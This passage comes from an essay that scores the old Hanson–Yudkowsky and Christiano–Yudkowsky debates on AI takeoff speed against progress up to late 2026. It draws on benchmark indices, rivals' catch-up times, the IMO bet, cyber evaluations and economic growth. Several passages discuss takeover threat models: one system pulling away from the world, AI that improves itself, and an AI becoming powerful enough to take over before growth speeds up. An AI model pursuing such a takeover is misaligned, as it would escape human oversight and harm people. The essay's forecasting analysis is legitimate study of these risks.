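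The advice to use the closest case also helps little when every case is distant. An expert who rates one past strike 8 out of 10 for similarity and another 3 has good reason to prefer the first. But if the expert rates farming 2 and industry 3 as precedents for AI, the difference may only reflect taste.

Researchers could measure how quickly accuracy falls as cases become less alike by forecasting the overruns of railway projects from other railways, then from roads and bridges, then from software and films, and comparing the errors at each step. Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones in AI, which could provide a similar test. If forecasts from distant categories were still more accurate than guesses on those milestones, there would be more reason to rely on them for events that happen only once.

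## What AI progress since 2008 says about the rival categories

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller forecasts during their debate, and by December 2026 events had settled a fair number of them. Only some of these forecasts follow from their categories. If AI is like farming and industry, output should one day double within weeks, rivals should copy the first project to succeed, and no project should get far ahead of the rest unnoticed. If AI is like the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, one system should become far more capable than everything else, and Yudkowsky thought a handful of insights might be enough to start this process. Both men also made forecasts about how people would build the machines, though neither category implies anything about that.

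### How people came to build AI

Hanson thought brain emulation slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first, which now looks wrong. Companies sell AI systems that write software and prove theorems, while emulating a human brain seems about as distant as it did in 2008. Yudkowsky did better, although today's programmers write only the procedure that trains a neural network, and the network learns the rest from data. He was also right about Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of facts by hand. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, but Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world, and the leading systems have been built without it.

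Yudkowsky wrongly guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. This fairly describes AlexNet in 2012, whose designers ran a familiar kind of network on graphics chips to make it much larger.

But better methods have mattered more than Hanson's remark suggests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers estimated that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year without any increase in computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, but it suggests that better algorithms and more computing power each account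 for a large share of the progress.

Hanson also thought an AI would need the knowledge that people have built up over centuries, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support. However, the most general systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better. I give these systems more weight because Go is a closed game in which a program can make its own practice material.

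### How fast improvements spread

The forecasts about copying are the most relevant to the categories, because Hanson's case for shared gains depended on innovations spreading to others. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with the AI that made them, since AI programs in 2008 had little in common. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and then settle on a few.

Hanson was right that AI systems can share improvements in methods. Nearly all leading systems now use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images. Learned knowledge is harder to transfer. Engineers can merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but usually only if both began as copies of the same network, and companies still train most new models largely from scratch. A company can also transfer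 some of what a rival's model has learned by training its own model on that model's answers.

The time it takes rivals to catch up is a more direct test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, the next-longest lead was a little over three months. Late in 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about four to five months of progress of one another.

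Chinese developers are not far behind, and several of them let anyone download their models. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 on the index in July 2026, a little over four months after the best American model passed that level.

These short leads are decent evidence for Hanson, but they come from human teams copying other human teams. They also cover only disclosed models, and a company may have a stronger one in-house. A three-month lead would also matter much more in the economy Hanson forecast, which would double six times in that period, so catch-up times would have to shrink as growth sped up. So far they have shrunk as progress sped up, since GPT-4's earlier lead lasted a year.

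### Hanson's forecast of a long wait

In September 2019 Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He compared the AI boom at the time with earlier ones, such as those of the 1960s and 1990s, when impressive demonstrations had also persuaded people that human-level AI was close. He said AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was an unusually large advance, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

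Hanson's argument also relied on progress being smooth. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will arrive in one large step at an unpredictable time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%. If it will take many small steps, and researchers can see that most of them remain, that chance is almost zero. Hanson thought innovation usually consists of small steps. He pointed out that the performance of the best locomotives rose fairly evenly over time, and that the few most famous papers don't dominate academic citations.

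AI has since advanced fairly smoothly, as he expected, but very fast. A century now looks far too long, although no system can yet do every job a person can. He misjudged how much progress was still needed and how quickly researchers would make it, neither of which can be inferred from the smoothness of progress.

He based this forecast on a different category, past booms in AI. He had derived much earlier dates from the growth transitions, and in his illustration the new growth mode first became noticeable in 2041. He had considered the timing the weakest part of that earlier forecast, but that timing looks better than the timing he predicted from the history of AI.

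In the same interview, Hanson said that intelligence consists mostly of having many specialised tools. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to replace a human researcher in biology would also be able to learn many other jobs. Ho and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They gave each model a single number for its overall capability, and on tests with more than 25 scores, that number explained an average of 71% of the variation. There were exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than expected at programming and worse at recognising places in pictures. The result fits Yudkowsky's view better, but companies also work on many skills at once, which would make scores rise together even if the skills were separate.

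| Forecast | Made by | State of play in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation slightly more likely to come first | Hanson | Contradicted |
| Hand-entered knowledge will be important | Hanson | Contradicted |
| AI designs will converge and improvements will spread | Hanson | Borne out |
| No project will leap far ahead unnoticed | Hanson | Borne out so far |
| Human-level AI is at least a century away | Hanson (2019) | Looks badly wrong |
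| World output will double in weeks | Hanson | Open |
| The gains will spread widely | Hanson | Open |
| A desktop computer could run a human-level mind | Yudkowsky | Nothing close to it so far |
| Improvements will stay with the AI that made them | Yudkowsky | Contradicted for human-made improvements |
| Advanced AI will be general | Yudkowsky | Mostly borne out |
| One AI will suddenly pull away from the world | Yudkowsky | Has not happened, still open |

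### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

By 2021 Paul Christiano had become the main defender of gradual progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) describes a series of exchanges in which Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to identify their disagreements. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would have some warning before the fastest growth began. He still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-third chance.

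His reason was that someone can nearly always build a slightly worse version of a thing first, and that someone will if a lot of money is at stake. His historical examples included farming, industry, ships and chess programs. Yudkowsky preferred nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors.

The evolution of humans was the most awkward case for Christiano. The split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees came about seven million years ago, and complex animals go back roughly 500 million. AI research was about 66 years old in 2021. If AI followed the same timetable, the step from chimpanzee to human would take

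$$66 \times \frac{7}{500} \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

which leaves little time for a four-year doubling. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities could lie within easy reach and go unused. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years before it thinks of hiring a sales department. AI companies are looking for useful abilities all the time, so they should pick up such improvements as they go.

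They disagreed in the same way about AI that improves AI. Christiano said that systems mediocre at this would come before systems great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour. He repeated his 2008 comparison with a nuclear pile.

Christiano has done well on this point. OpenAI's Codex was already helping programmers write code in 2021. According to Globaia, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. If the estimate is roughly right, the mediocre stage has lasted at least five years, though the last stretch could still be short.

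Christiano also expected investors to put hundreds of billions of dollars or more into AI, and they have. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that they would. Christiano had explained AlphaGo's jump by the small amount of money in the field at the time, so the past few years are a fairer test of gradual progress than AlphaGo was.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything on which their views implied different results within a few years. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the best school-age mathematicians try to solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their odds. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest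 problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison recounts that people first translated the problems into formal language, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold within the time allowed, working from the problems in ordinary language. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered, and that the organisers certified its result. Christiano confirmed that a prediction market on whether an AI would reach gold should resolve as yes.

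Yudkowsky therefore won, but by a modest amount. The result was twice as likely on his odds as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally would move to trusting Yudkowsky two to one. Both did badly in absolute terms. Their Brier scores are

$$(0.16-1)^2 \approx 0.71 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.08-1)^2 \approx 0.85$$

when saying 50% would have scored 0.25. One commenter had said 30% at the time, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up better, since neither gold-winning system solved the sixth problem in 2025.

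The bet is an even weaker test of whether progress is sudden or gradual. Christiano had said beforehand that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was little investment and almost no trend to extrapolate. He also said that losing would raise his estimate of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about progress, because the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. Moving from silver one year to gold the next is also the kind of progress Christiano's view predicts, though it came sooner than he expected.

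### Smooth on an index

The index best shows whether AI as a whole has advanced in jumps. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, and by 14 points a year afterwards. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and none was more than about six weeks ahead of the straight line through their scores.

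The pace changed so much that OpenAI's o1 was about 16 months ahead of the older, slower trend when it came out in December 2024. But part of the smoothness comes from drawing a new line after the pace changed, because a line fitted to a group of points always runs close to them. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress became nearly twice as fast in April 2024. When they tried their method on artificial data with no speedup, it found one 38% of the time, and they recommend treating such a finding as a reason to look further. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also began to grow faster in 2024, which supports their finding.

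None of these jumps comes near the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required to record a discontinuity. That standard is very hard to meet in a field that moves this fast, because ten years of progress at the current rate would be 140 points, and the weakest and strongest models on the index are only 108 points apart. Seven months of progress in AI may also matter more than ten years of progress in the size of ships.

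Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best candidate for a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen computer security tests, most of which involved exploiting known software flaws. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly.

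The practical effects looked much more abrupt. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in their software, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million of free use to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with as much effort. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi concluded that the model did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but had crossed a threshold at which these abilities became frightening.

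### Sudden in a list of achievements

AI solved several famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding how well computers can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November.

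Navier–Stokes and Riemann are two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the 26 years before that autumn. If we treat this as a trend and apply AI Impacts' formula, solving two more within three months is a jump of about 52 years. One earlier solution is far too little to establish a trend, so the figure is unreliable, but it shows how different the same period can look on another metric.

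The model that Ho and colleagues used helps to explain the difference. They assumed that an AI's score on a test depends on its capability $C$ and the test's difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is high when the questions in the test are all about equally hard. The score rises from 10% to 90% when capability increases by about $4.4/\alpha$. If capability grows at a steady 0.55 units a year, that rise takes one year when $\alpha$ is 8 and five weeks when $\alpha$ is 80. A single theorem is an extreme example, because a proof is either complete or it isn't. AI may prove several theorems of similar difficulty at nearly the same time.

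Yudkowsky had made this objection to Christiano in 2021. He said one can always find smooth underlying trends, but nobody knows where on them the important abilities will appear. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast gradual change in things people care about too, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does, and that Yudkowsky should name a better measure if he disliked those.

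Both points are sound. An index can show that something is coming, but not what it will be. Effort also affects the list of achievements, since a company has to decide to apply its AI to a problem before the AI can solve it. Epoch AI's data stop in August 2026, before the mathematical results. The trend in those data implied a best score of about 169 in early December, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. A score well above 175 for the models behind the proofs would be evidence of a real jump in general ability.

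### No speedup in world output yet

Hanson and Christiano both made their main forecasts about world output, and its growth rate has hardly changed. The International Monetary Fund estimated growth at 3.3% in 2024, and in October 2025 it forecast 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. At those rates the world economy doubles every 21 to 23 years. Christiano expected output to double in eight years before it first doubled in two, and even an eight-year doubling would need growth of about 9% a year.

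This fits every category. A new growth mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, so Hanson would not expect to see it in total output at first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades however quickly AI improves. Yudkowsky thought regulation might keep useful AI out of the economy until an AI was already powerful enough to take over, in which case economic growth would not speed up beforehand.

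### Which results separate the categories

The mathematical results count against taw's category of failed prophecies and against Hanson's comparison with earlier AI booms. They don't help us choose between Hanson's growth transitions and Yudkowsky's new kinds of optimisation, because both imply that machines will eventually outdo people at this kind of work. Smooth progress on the index doesn't help much either, because Yudkowsky's scenario allows for years of steady improvement before the jump.

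The speed of copying is moderately strong evidence for Hanson's category over Yudkowsky's. It isn't stronger because Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about an AI that improves itself, and people still direct most of the work at AI companies. That is now changing, so the length of the leads is becoming better evidence. Suppose one company's progress doubles to 28 points a year while its rivals continue at 14. After a year it will have gained 14 points on them, about four times the size of a three-month lead today. If the rivals speed up as well, the leads will stay short, as Hanson's category implies. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it can't show which of these is happening.
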